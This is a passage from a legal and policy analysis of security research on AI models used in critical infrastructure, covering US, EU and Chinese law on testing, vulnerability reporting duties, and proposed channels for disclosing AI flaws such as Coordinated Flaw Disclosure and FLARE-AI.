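Researchers increasingly use AI agents for testing, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court gave the first indication of who is responsible for what an agent does. The Ninth Circuit lifted an order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. The court treated Perplexity's browsing agent as "a tool, not a person", so the user directing the agent is the one accessing the site. By that reasoning, a researcher whose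 agent enters a supplier's server has entered it personally. The ruling came at a preliminary stage and covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart.

Congress has not added protection for good-faith research to the CFAA. A White House memorandum of 12 August 2026 let vetted American companies run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but according to the next issue of *Policy Pulse*, it neither amended the CFAA nor mentioned good-faith research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), also from disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted research in any of the ten bills. The bills regulate companies that develop the most advanced AI models, so they would rarely affect someone testing an anomaly detector.

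Whether attacks on models need their own law is debatable. Participants in a 2022 workshop summarised by Musser and colleagues saw no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws for such attacks, but they wanted agencies with authority over cybersecurity to clarify how AI flaws fit their existing rules.

Suppliers can reduce researchers' legal risk themselves, because liability under the CFAA depends on authorisation. CISA's 2026 guide encourages them to promise researchers that testing within the published rules is authorised, though *Policy Pulse* describes the guide as soft law that changes no statute. *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a standard promise of this kind for AI, which HackerOne launched in January 2026. A supplier can make such a promise only for its own systems, so it cannot authorise anyone to test its detector inside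 a customer's water plant.

### The copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) also restricts researchers who want to look inside a product. It forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. An industrial supplier may encrypt the software that contains its model, so extracting the model for testing could break this law even if the researcher owns the device.

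Every three years, the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary exemptions to section 1201 on the Register's recommendation. One covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner or operator. Researchers can still be liable under other laws, such as the CFAA. The exemption is not limited to consumer products, so industrial equipment qualifies. Petitioners for its renewal cited research on voting machines and devices used in finance (Federal Register, 2024).

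In 2024 the Register declined to recommend a repair exemption for industrial equipment in general, for lack of evidence, and supported one only for retail-level commercial food preparation equipment. An engineer thus has clearer permission to bypass a controller's lock to look for a security flaw than to repair the machine.

The research exemption covers computer programs, but it is unsettled whether a file of model weights is a computer program, or whether copyright protects it at all. If copyright does not protect the file, section 1201 does not cover a digital lock that protects only that file. The question rarely matters in practice, because industrial products usually keep the model and ordinary software behind the same lock.

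In 2024 researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study the "trustworthiness" of generative AI, for example by looking for biased or sexually explicit outputs. Opponents called the proposal too broad and premature. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, supported an exemption and cited academics who said that section 1201 had a chilling effect on their work. The Register of Copyrights recommended refusing it because she found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their online platforms, which an exemption would not change.

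IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes a Copyright Office official who stressed that the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this reasoning because it means that some ways of testing AI do not break the law in the first place. The decision concerned generative AI that companies offer online, so the ordinary security exemption still covers a researcher who tests a detector inside a purchased industrial device.

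Specter's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* is one of the requests to keep the security exemption in the next round, which is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. If renewed, the security exemption would last until October 2030. The Office has also grouped requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

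### Protection for researchers in Europe

The European Union leaves criminal law largely to its member states, so a researcher's legal position varies by country. The legal scholars Rampášek and Mesarčík conclude that EU law lacks a coherent framework to protect security researchers, particularly those who work outside institutions.

NIS2, the 2022 directive on cybersecurity in energy, water, manufacturing and other sectors, requires each member state to name one of its national incident response teams as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator contacts the affected organisations, helps the finder, negotiates the timetable, and accepts anonymous reports. A finder who doesn't know which supplier to approach can go to the coordinator, although the directive was written for ordinary products and services. The directive's preamble only encourages member states to protect researchers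 from prosecution and civil claims. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Protecting Good Faith Security Research* argues that countries that provide this legal certainty will gain security and skilled people.

Belgium has gone furthest in protecting researchers. Since 2023 its law has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's prior consent, provided they have no intent to defraud or harm, do only what is necessary and proportionate, and notify both the organisation and the national response team. Since October 2024 they have had to send a first notice within 24 hours of discovery and a fuller one within 72 hours. They may publish only with the response team's agreement.

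The last condition would be a large change for academics who write about models. A Belgian group that found a weakness in a utility's forecasting model through unannounced testing could lose its protection by posting a preprint. A group that tested its own model on public data would not need the protection.

Portugal added a similar defence to its cybercrime law in December 2025. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) treats it as one of two signs that governments see researchers as partners. To qualify, a researcher must report immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, must not seek payment beyond normal professional earnings, and must delete any data obtained no later than ten days after the fix. The law rules out several techniques, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, and deleting or altering data. The ban on altering data could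 matter for research on evasion, because falsifying readings on a running system to see how its detector responds arguably counts as altering data, though merely finding that outsiders could falsify them does not.

Woolslayer's other sign was that the British government had indicated it might add a statutory defence for security research to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which has none. In March 2026 the government was still working out the scope of the defence, according to *Policy Pulse*.

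In Germany it is a crime to bypass the security on data without permission, and the criminal code makes no exception for good intentions. The justice ministry drafted an exception for researchers in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed that month. The next government promised legal certainty for security research in its 2025 coalition agreement.

Another German proposal could make researchers warier of reporting flaws to the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI. According to *Policy Pulse*, a draft law of July 2026 would have the BSI pass vulnerabilities, including unfixed ones, to the foreign intelligence service. Researchers report flaws to the BSI because it is a defensive agency, and they might not want their reports to help an offensive one.

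Latvia's proposal deals with infrastructure most directly. On 29 July 2026 its defence ministry opened a consultation on a law that would let people look for vulnerabilities in the systems of essential service providers and critical infrastructure operators. They could do only what is needed to find, verify and report a flaw, without disproportionately burdening the system or endangering its security, data or continuous operation. Organisations that received a report would have to notify the national authority and fix the problem.

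*Policy Pulse* objects that protection under the Latvian draft depends on what happens to the system, not on the researcher's intent or care, so a careful researcher could lose it because a fragile system crashed. The objection is serious for industrial equipment, some of which is old. The rule is easier to defend from the operator's side, because a crashed pumping station does the same damage whatever the researcher intended. The draft also leaves the criminal code unchanged. According to the ministry's explanatory note, permitted access would not be a crime, but the note doesn't bind courts.

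### The Cyber Resilience Act

The laws above mostly concern the finder, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) concerns the supplier. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network. This includes an industrial monitoring package and any detector that comes inside it, so the supplier can't exclude the detector by calling it a model. The CRA does not apply to a forecasting model that a utility builds for its own use, because the utility never puts it on the market.

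Reporting duties were due to start on 11 September 2026, and *Policy Pulse* still listed that date in mid-August. They extend to products that were already on sale. A supplier that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
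- a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available

The supplier must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and any mitigation they can apply. Severe incidents that affect a product's security follow a similar timetable, with the final report due within a month.

The CRA's definition of a vulnerability is broader than the CVE Program's. It includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for bypassing imperfect detectors. If an intruder falsified a water company's tank level readings and the detector raised no alarm, the detector's supplier could decline to assign a CVE ID and still have to tell the authorities within a day. This reading is untested, and a supplier might argue that the intruder exploited the plant's network and the detector merely missed the intrusion.

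Academic findings do not trigger the reporting duty. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, and the preamble specifically excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. Even if ten papers have been published on how to defeat a detector, its supplier does not have to report the flaw until someone exploits it against a customer.

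The rest of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027. Suppliers will have to run a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, publish a contact address, test their products regularly, and report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maker. A supplier that bought its detector from another company would therefore have to warn the company that can retrain it. According to Skadden's *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity* (2026), products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and suppliers must fix later ones without delay through security updates.

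Those two requirements are hard to apply to models, since nobody knows how to remove evasion entirely. The CRA softens the first by defining an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". A result on SWaT recordings would not show that a vulnerability meets this definition, but a test of the supplier's own product might. Suppliers therefore have some incentive not to run that test, though they also have a duty to test regularly. The requirements also depend on a risk assessment, so a supplier could argue that a second sensor and a human check make the remaining weakness acceptable. Regulators haven't yet had to decide whether to accept that argument.

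Some security professionals worry that the reporting rules will discourage companies from listening to researchers. Kelly's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"* quotes one critic who says the field has spent ten years trying to remove friction and that anything that brings it back is bad. The rules exclude good-faith findings, which should limit the effect, but a researcher's report could prompt a supplier to check its records and find that an attacker had already exploited the vulnerability.

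The United States has no general equivalent of the CRA. Its main new duty comes from a 2022 law that, once CISA issues the final rule, will require infrastructure operators to report incidents to the agency within 72 hours. CISA had postponed the rule from October 2025 to May 2026, and in April *Policy Pulse* expected a lapse in funding to delay it further. In the EU, NIS2 already requires operators to report significant incidents and to give a first warning within 24 hours. Neither law requires an operator to report a model weakness that has not yet caused an incident.

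### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that names attacks on models. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 15, such systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. The Article requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

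However, many models in a plant are not safety components. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as those that monitor water pressure. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count. A pressure-monitoring model would therefore qualify, but an intrusion detector would not, even though academics have attacked intrusion detectors far more often than most other models in plants. A detector sold to catch both failing valves and intruders might qualify because it monitors the valves. A demand forecaster probably doesn't qualify, because it helps to schedule generation and does not directly protect infrastructure or people.

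Under the AI Act, an operator that builds a safety component for its own use has the same duties as a company that sells one. The Act can therefore cover an in-house model that neither the CVE Program nor the CRA covers. It does not cover models developed solely for scientific research, which excludes nearly all benchmark findings.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national regulator. The provider generally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, so the other laws will matter more for some infrastructure companies. As under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a researcher's demonstration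 is not an incident.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applied these high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure systems. If that amendment is adopted, suppliers of water-pressure monitors will have roughly the same deadline for the AI Act as for the main part of the CRA. A high-risk product that meets the CRA's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's.

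### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, companies that provide network products in China, including hardware and software, have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Unlike the CRA, the Chinese rule applies even if there has been no attack. Suppliers must therefore report findings from good-faith research, whether or not they have a fix. Analysts outside China have reported that the ministry shares these reports with the country's intelligence service.

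The rule also bars researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the supplier has a remedy, unless they first assess the matter with the supplier and report to the authorities. They may not publish details of vulnerabilities in systems that operators are using, or give unpublished vulnerability information to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's supplier.

The last restriction is the most awkward for an international team. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai and a colleague in Delft find that a European company's detector misses falsified readings. The researcher in Shanghai can tell the company, but sending the results to Delft before publication could break the rule. If the colleague in Delft instead found a flaw alone and reported it to a Chinese supplier, Chinese law would require the supplier to inform the ministry within two days, so the ministry would learn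 of the flaw during the embargo even if the colleague had never contacted it.

The rule does not specify whether a model has a vulnerability if it can be misled. A detector inside a commercial package is part of a network product, so a cautious supplier would probably report a way to mislead it. A detector that a group has trained itself on public recordings is harder to describe as anyone's network product.

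The main supplier duties apply to the three running cases as follows:

| Rule | Vendor model | In-house model | Benchmark finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRA reporting, due from 11 September 2026 | Yes, once an attacker has exploited the flaw | No | No |
| CRA product requirements, from 11 December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act high-risk rules, date subject to amendment | Only if it is a safety component | Only if it is a safety component | No |
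| China's two-day rule | Probably, if the product is on sale in China | Unclear | Probably not |

### Protected infrastructure information

The United States also protects some information about infrastructure from release. The energy regulator, FERC, controls Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), which includes engineering details and vulnerability information about the power grid that could help someone plan an attack. Congress strengthened the protection in 2015. The protection covers information that federal agencies produce or receive and exempts it from public records requests.

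Under a 2002 law, a company that voluntarily gives the government information about its infrastructure can ask for it to be treated as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). Officials may not release PCII under public records laws, and federal employees who knowingly disclose it without authority can face prosecution. If a utility told CISA that its forecasting model was easy to mislead and the report received PCII status, outsiders could not get it through a public records request.

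Neither scheme lets the government control what academics work out for themselves. The 2002 law expressly preserves people's right to obtain the same kind of information by other lawful means and to use it. A paper like Wang's 2009 study of the western US grid, which used public data, would fall outside both schemes, even though it sounded alarming to members of Congress.

Academics become bound by confidentiality terms when they accept protected material. A researcher can ask FERC for CEII, for example to build a realistic grid model, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement that limits what the resulting paper can include. Similar terms bind a researcher who receives a utility's data under contract. A group that wants to publish its data and code, as conferences encourage, may therefore have a legal reason to use a public benchmark instead of a real network.

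A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, including vulnerabilities, with the government and each other. *Policy Pulse* listed it as due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. Without that protection, a utility's lawyers would have more reason to object to warning another utility about a model that both utilities use.

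### A product, a plant and a dataset

The law treats the same attack very differently depending on where the researcher tries it.

If a university buys a monitoring package and tests its detector in a laboratory against a simulated tank, the CFAA presents little difficulty, because the university owns the computers and can authorise the test. The security exemption lets the researchers bypass a lock on the lawfully acquired device. If the package sends readings to the supplier's servers for analysis, the researchers need the supplier's permission to test the part that runs there.

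The licence may still forbid reverse engineering or publishing test results, and the supplier could sue for breach of contract. An EU software directive entitles lawful users to observe, study and test a program while running it, and contract terms that remove this right have no effect. Even groundless claims can deter people. Participants in research that Lawfare describes had legal worries that included the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and defamation.

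Testing the same detector in a working water plant requires the operator's permission in most countries. Without it, a researcher in the United States has no copyright exemption, may violate the CFAA, and depends on prosecutors accepting the research as good-faith. That would be hard to show, because the definition of good faith requires a method designed to avoid harm, and an outsider can't know what the plant will do when its detector fails. The supplier's consent does not replace the operator's. Belgium and Portugal protect some testing without consent, but only the minimum needed to establish that a vulnerability exists. A researcher who kept altering readings to measure how often the detector failed, as a scientific paper would require, might go beyond that minimum.

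When an operator gives a researcher permission to test its model, their contract sets the limits. The operator can allow tests on a copy of the model and require the researcher to delay publication or leave out the plant's name. The researcher then has a duty of confidence that someone testing a public dataset would not have.

Anti-hacking law and the rules against bypassing locks hardly apply to a group that trains its own detector on SWaT recordings, because it doesn't enter anyone else's computer or bypass a lock. The group must still respect any terms attached to the data, and members working in China would have to consider the limits on sharing abroad. None of the American or European laws described here requires the group to notify anyone before publishing, or requires a supplier to check its own product for the same weakness when the paper appears. From December 2027, the CRA's duty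 to test products regularly may lead some suppliers to make that check.

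## Separate reporting channels and the strain on existing ones

Two teams have designed procedures specifically for reporting flaws in AI: Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (2024) and FLARE-AI (2026). The organisations that already handle vulnerability reports have become overloaded, because AI tools now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can check them.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

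Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope" of its design. They widened the term partly because many serious reports, especially about bias, don't meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. They also argue that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states, so a reviewer often can't settle a report by checking whether an exploit works. Under their definition, if a supplier promised that its demand forecaster would be equally accurate everywhere, underestimating demand in poorer districts could be a flaw even with no attacker involved.

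The CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, while Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would judge each model against its own extended model card. The card describes the model's purpose and performance, called its intent, and lists its limits, called its scope. The scope can include known problems that the supplier can't or won't fix in the next year. One sample card, for a malware detector, gives a 10% miss rate for each customer with more than 100 devices.

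This would suit the vendor model in one way. If a supplier promised in its card that its detector recognised falsified tank levels and the detector didn't, the finder would have a valid report, regardless of the CVE rules on imperfect detection. But the supplier could list falsified readings as a known problem and so exclude every such report. Cattell and colleagues give a similar sample entry for a malware detector with a known weakness that its maker does not plan to address. The proposal also has a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people rely on the model for it, but it is meant for general-purpose models.

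To report a flaw, a finder would submit sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have given. The supplier would check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour is in scope and goes against how the model is meant to behave. A finder who disagreed could appeal to an independent panel. If the supplier claimed the finder had picked unusually hard cases, it could show the panel its own test data without publishing it.

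Cattell and colleagues don't want a supplier to have sole authority over a report, especially when nobody else can verify the problem, as is usual with industrial detectors. They call this a significant departure from how supplier CNAs work, although the CVE Program also has Roots to hear disputes. They expect finders and suppliers to settle most reports without the panel.

The reporting system would also keep the samples from each accepted report and rerun them on later versions of the model, because retraining can bring back an old flaw. If a water company's supplier retrains its detector every year, the company would know whether last year's fix still worked, which it couldn't learn from a CVE ID.

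Cattell and colleagues planned to test the procedure in 2024 at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, in an event called Generative Red Team 2. Participants would get model cards, prepare statistically valid reports with testing software from the UK AI Safety Institute, and send them to the suppliers, with independent experts to mediate. *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a note Cattell wrote for AI Village, which ran the event, describes the process as mostly untested and the event as a trial of part of it.

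Neither the paper nor the note reports results. The design also limits what the trial could show about infrastructure. The trial used generative AI, the suppliers had agreed to take part, and the organisers planned to publish all the data. An operator could hardly agree to publish all the data for a model that protects a working plant.

### FLARE-AI

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead leave the judging to existing organisations. They built an open-source online form that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several recipients. Ghosh worked on both proposals, and two members of the FLARE-AI team work at CERT.

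Their definition of a flaw differs from Cattell's. It covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is close to the second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability but includes more kinds of policy. "Flaw" can therefore mean a departure from the supplier's documentation in Cattell's proposal and a violation of an unwritten policy in theirs.

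Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 reporting systems. Only three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms also vary greatly in length:

| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous? | Required fields | All fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 | 23 to 29 |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | No | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 |
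| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | No | 15 | 53 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | No | 6 | 13 to 19 |
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | No | 4 | 7 |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw in any system | Yes | 6 | 17 to 30 |

CISA has several forms, and the one in this comparison is for reporting incidents. It shows little about how someone who finds a weakness in an industrial product would report it. CISA accepts such reports anonymously.

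Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT, CISA or MITRE. This is another explanation for the zero-notification custom. People who file reports wanted short forms, but people who receive them wanted more detail, such as the model's version and how the user accessed it.

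Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to. Only CERT/CC and Google ask this on their forms. The question would be particularly useful for academic findings, because a coordinator needs to know whether a preprint will appear soon.

None of the 32 organisations in the consultation was a utility, a supplier of industrial equipment or a sector's information-sharing centre. The consultation therefore reflects the needs of AI companies and their critics, which may differ from those of a water company.

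The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so the form directs people who find it to the proper authorities instead of taking their reports. Other finders see only the questions relevant to their case. They can download the finished report or choose recipients from dozens of AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. The format is designed to fit the systems of organisations including CERT/CC and CISA.

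Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found before, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the confusing parts. This is reasonable evidence that people can fill in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### In-house models and sensitive findings

Neither proposal suits a utility's in-house model very well. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure depends on a model card that outsiders can read, and an electricity company that built a forecaster for its own staff has no reason to publish one. The company could still use parts of the procedure, such as keeping the samples from old reports and testing the model on them after each retraining.

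FLARE-AI accepts reports about any system, so a finder could write up the forecaster's weakness, download the report and send it to the company privately. The automatic routing would help less because it picks recipients partly from the model that the finder names, which works for a well-known chatbot but not for a forecaster that only one company uses.

Sensitive information is harder to handle. When the flaw is in a detector, the finder's samples are inputs that get past it, so the evidence of the flaw would also help an intruder. The panel proposed by Cattell and colleagues comes closest to a solution, since it can see a supplier's confidential data. FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally and lets the finder control who receives them, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Still, a finder who sent a report to a public database as well as the operator could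 accidentally expose a plant named in it. Neither proposal seems to have rules for legally protected material, such as some of a grid company's engineering data.

### Channels already open

Some existing channels accept reports about AI. CERT/CC, which has an AI security incident response team, takes vulnerability reports about any system. In January, CISA (2025) published a playbook that explains how its industry partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA will do with it.

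Companies also share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), such as WaterISAC. Nearly all serve a single sector. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one dedicated to AI, which would be the first for a technology. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the new centre would probably help the government alert infrastructure operators to new threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said at the time that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline.

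IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing centre, doubts that the government needs anything new. It says the government can already share intelligence on AI-driven threats through existing trusted procedures. IT-ISAC has an interest in the answer, but its point is fair for utilities, which already get warnings from their own sector's centre. However, an AI centre might have staff who can judge a machine-learning experiment, which a sector centre may lack.

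Support for the existing centres has become less certain. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that state and local governments are handling more of their own cyber defence after changes in federal support for MS-ISAC, their information-sharing centre. Many of these governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff. Local governments run many water systems, so some of the operators least able to test a model are also losing help.

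The forum where federal agencies and infrastructure companies coordinated had lapsed for over a year. The Department of Homeland Security replaced it on 1 July 2026 with ANCHOR-CI, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). The new charter omits the liability protections that companies valued in the old one, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains.

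The separate law that protects companies when they share threat information now expires on 11 December 2026, after Congress extended it in September. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says that a White House AI task force discussed on 12 November how to encourage operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted no rule.

### The surge in software flaws

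AI affects vulnerability reporting in two ways. Models can contain flaws, as the misled detector did, and they can find flaws in ordinary software. Nearly all the growth in reports comes from models finding flaws in ordinary software.

In April 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported forecasts of 50,000 to 70,000 new CVE records for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025. The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

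The effect on risk is less clear. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on AI-enabled discovery, one speaker argued that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number that attackers exploit. But Clubic reports that the exploited share has stayed near 1.4%, which would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with roughly 670 in 2025.

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the forum. Some participants had seen report volumes rise at least tenfold. According to the CVE Program, they said the main bottleneck was now checking reports, because AI tools produce duplicates, invented evidence and long, polished descriptions of flaws that don't exist. AI also saved them work, for example in drafting CVE records and reproducing problems, but most still described growing backlogs, and many mentioned burnout. The organisers treated their survey of participants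 as a trial run. It probably shows the most affected part of the field, because it reached people who chose to attend, and the largest group of them evaluated reports or assigned IDs for a living.

A CISA representative told the forum that overloaded suppliers may fail to validate findings before the disclosure date. This matters for machine learning models because only the supplier can test most industrial detectors. Participants also complained that finders report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities without demonstrating any effect on security. A tired analyst could mistake an honest report that a detector misses some anomalies for one of these.

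Otto (2026) reports in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* that some open-source maintainers no longer accept AI-generated security reports.

The CVE Program has responded with a six-month trial, described in *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, in which AI labs can assign CVE IDs to flaws they find in other companies' products. A person must validate each finding, and the lab must provide reproducible evidence and, when feasible, a fix or mitigation.

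A lab cannot assign an ID to a vulnerability in a product whose supplier is a CNA or is listed by name under another CNA, such as CERT@VDE. Otherwise, the lab can assign the ID and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so. The lab must still notify suppliers before disclosure, but 72 hours is very short for a small maker of pump controllers. The pilot also recommends testing products from unresponsive suppliers and suppliers that aren't CNAs, which could include a lot of industrial equipment. These rules give small manufacturers a new reason to join a CNA.

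The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has also analysed a narrower range of records since April 2026, so users depend more on what the CNA wrote. This is a particular problem for flaws in models, since in one of the few existing records, for Proofpoint's email filter, the CNA left the product fields blank. In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the NVD. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes intended to rebuild the system around CVE.

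### Gold Eagle and CISA's capacity

The US government has focused its main new effort on software flaws. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate how AI companies, software suppliers and infrastructure operators find and fix vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities.

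The same order directed CISA to issue new directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and to help local utilities and others get AI security tools, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Federal priorities are therefore moving towards faster patching, while most plants still wait for a planned outage to install patches. This approach is also a poor fit for detectors that their suppliers can't fully fix.

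SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how the initiative would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them. It was also not open to the public in July (McDonald Hopkins, *Gold Eagle Initiative*, 2026), so a university group could not send it a finding directly.

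In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown asks how long participants would keep findings to themselves and whether suppliers could tell customers outside the programme. If participants kept findings for a long time and suppliers could not tell outside customers, large operators inside Gold Eagle would learn of a flaw well before a small water company outside it.

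Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, but they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful to a plant that has one maintenance stop a year and far more advisories than it can act on.

CISA is a partner in Gold Eagle, but it has lost much of its staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that more than a thousand people had left, including many key experts in AI security and other areas. Andersen insisted that the agency was ready for its new role. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape AI policy. The losses have not stopped its routine work, as it kept publishing industrial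 advisories at a steady pace in November. But judging whether a finder has misled a detector is not routine, and the people who could do it may have left.

CISA also has no visible role in the White House's AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warn that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with those operators and another with incident reporting, both areas CISA knows well.

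### One system or two

The best argument for a single system is that operators already use it. A utility's security team reads CISA's advisories and searches for CVE IDs, and with a separate system it would have to learn to check a second list. AVID's separate list is a discouraging example, since few entries ever reached it. Andersen expressed a similar worry about information sharing, saying the government wants to get the planned AI centre right so that industry doesn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later.

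Some flaws would also belong on both lists. If the models in Rockwell Automation's LogixAI used data from its badly configured database, the misconfiguration would be both an ordinary vulnerability and a cause of wrong predictions. The warning would then be either split between the two lists or repeated on both.

Supporters of a separate reporting system for machine learning argue that the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability excludes too much. It leaves out forecasting models that are biased or out of date, and usually detectors that an intruder can evade. Widening the definition to cover these flaws could let in complaints about every kind of software when analysts are already overwhelmed. A separate body could also hire people who know how to check a model's error rate.

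Moving reports of AI vulnerabilities to a separate channel would hardly lighten the load on existing ones. Maugeri's count of adversarial AI records averages about 130 a year, and even ten times as many would be little more than 1% of the CVE records published in 2026. A separate channel would mainly help the people who find these vulnerabilities, because their unusual reports would no longer wait behind thousands of software bugs for an analyst who may not understand them.

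FLARE-AI is a compromise that uses a separate form to send reports to the existing organisations. It would help a researcher who has never heard of CERT/CC, and a standard report is easier to sort. But it adds no analysts at those organisations, and making it easy to send one report to dozens of recipients could produce more of the duplicates that participants complained about in July. Before many people use the form, the team would need to show that recipients can recognise copies of the same report.

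For critical infrastructure, the choice between separate and existing reporting channels matters most for benchmark findings, because someone can already act on reports about vendor and in-house models. A university group that finds a vulnerability in a detector trained on public recordings would benefit most from a channel where someone can assess the experiment and notify suppliers of similar products.
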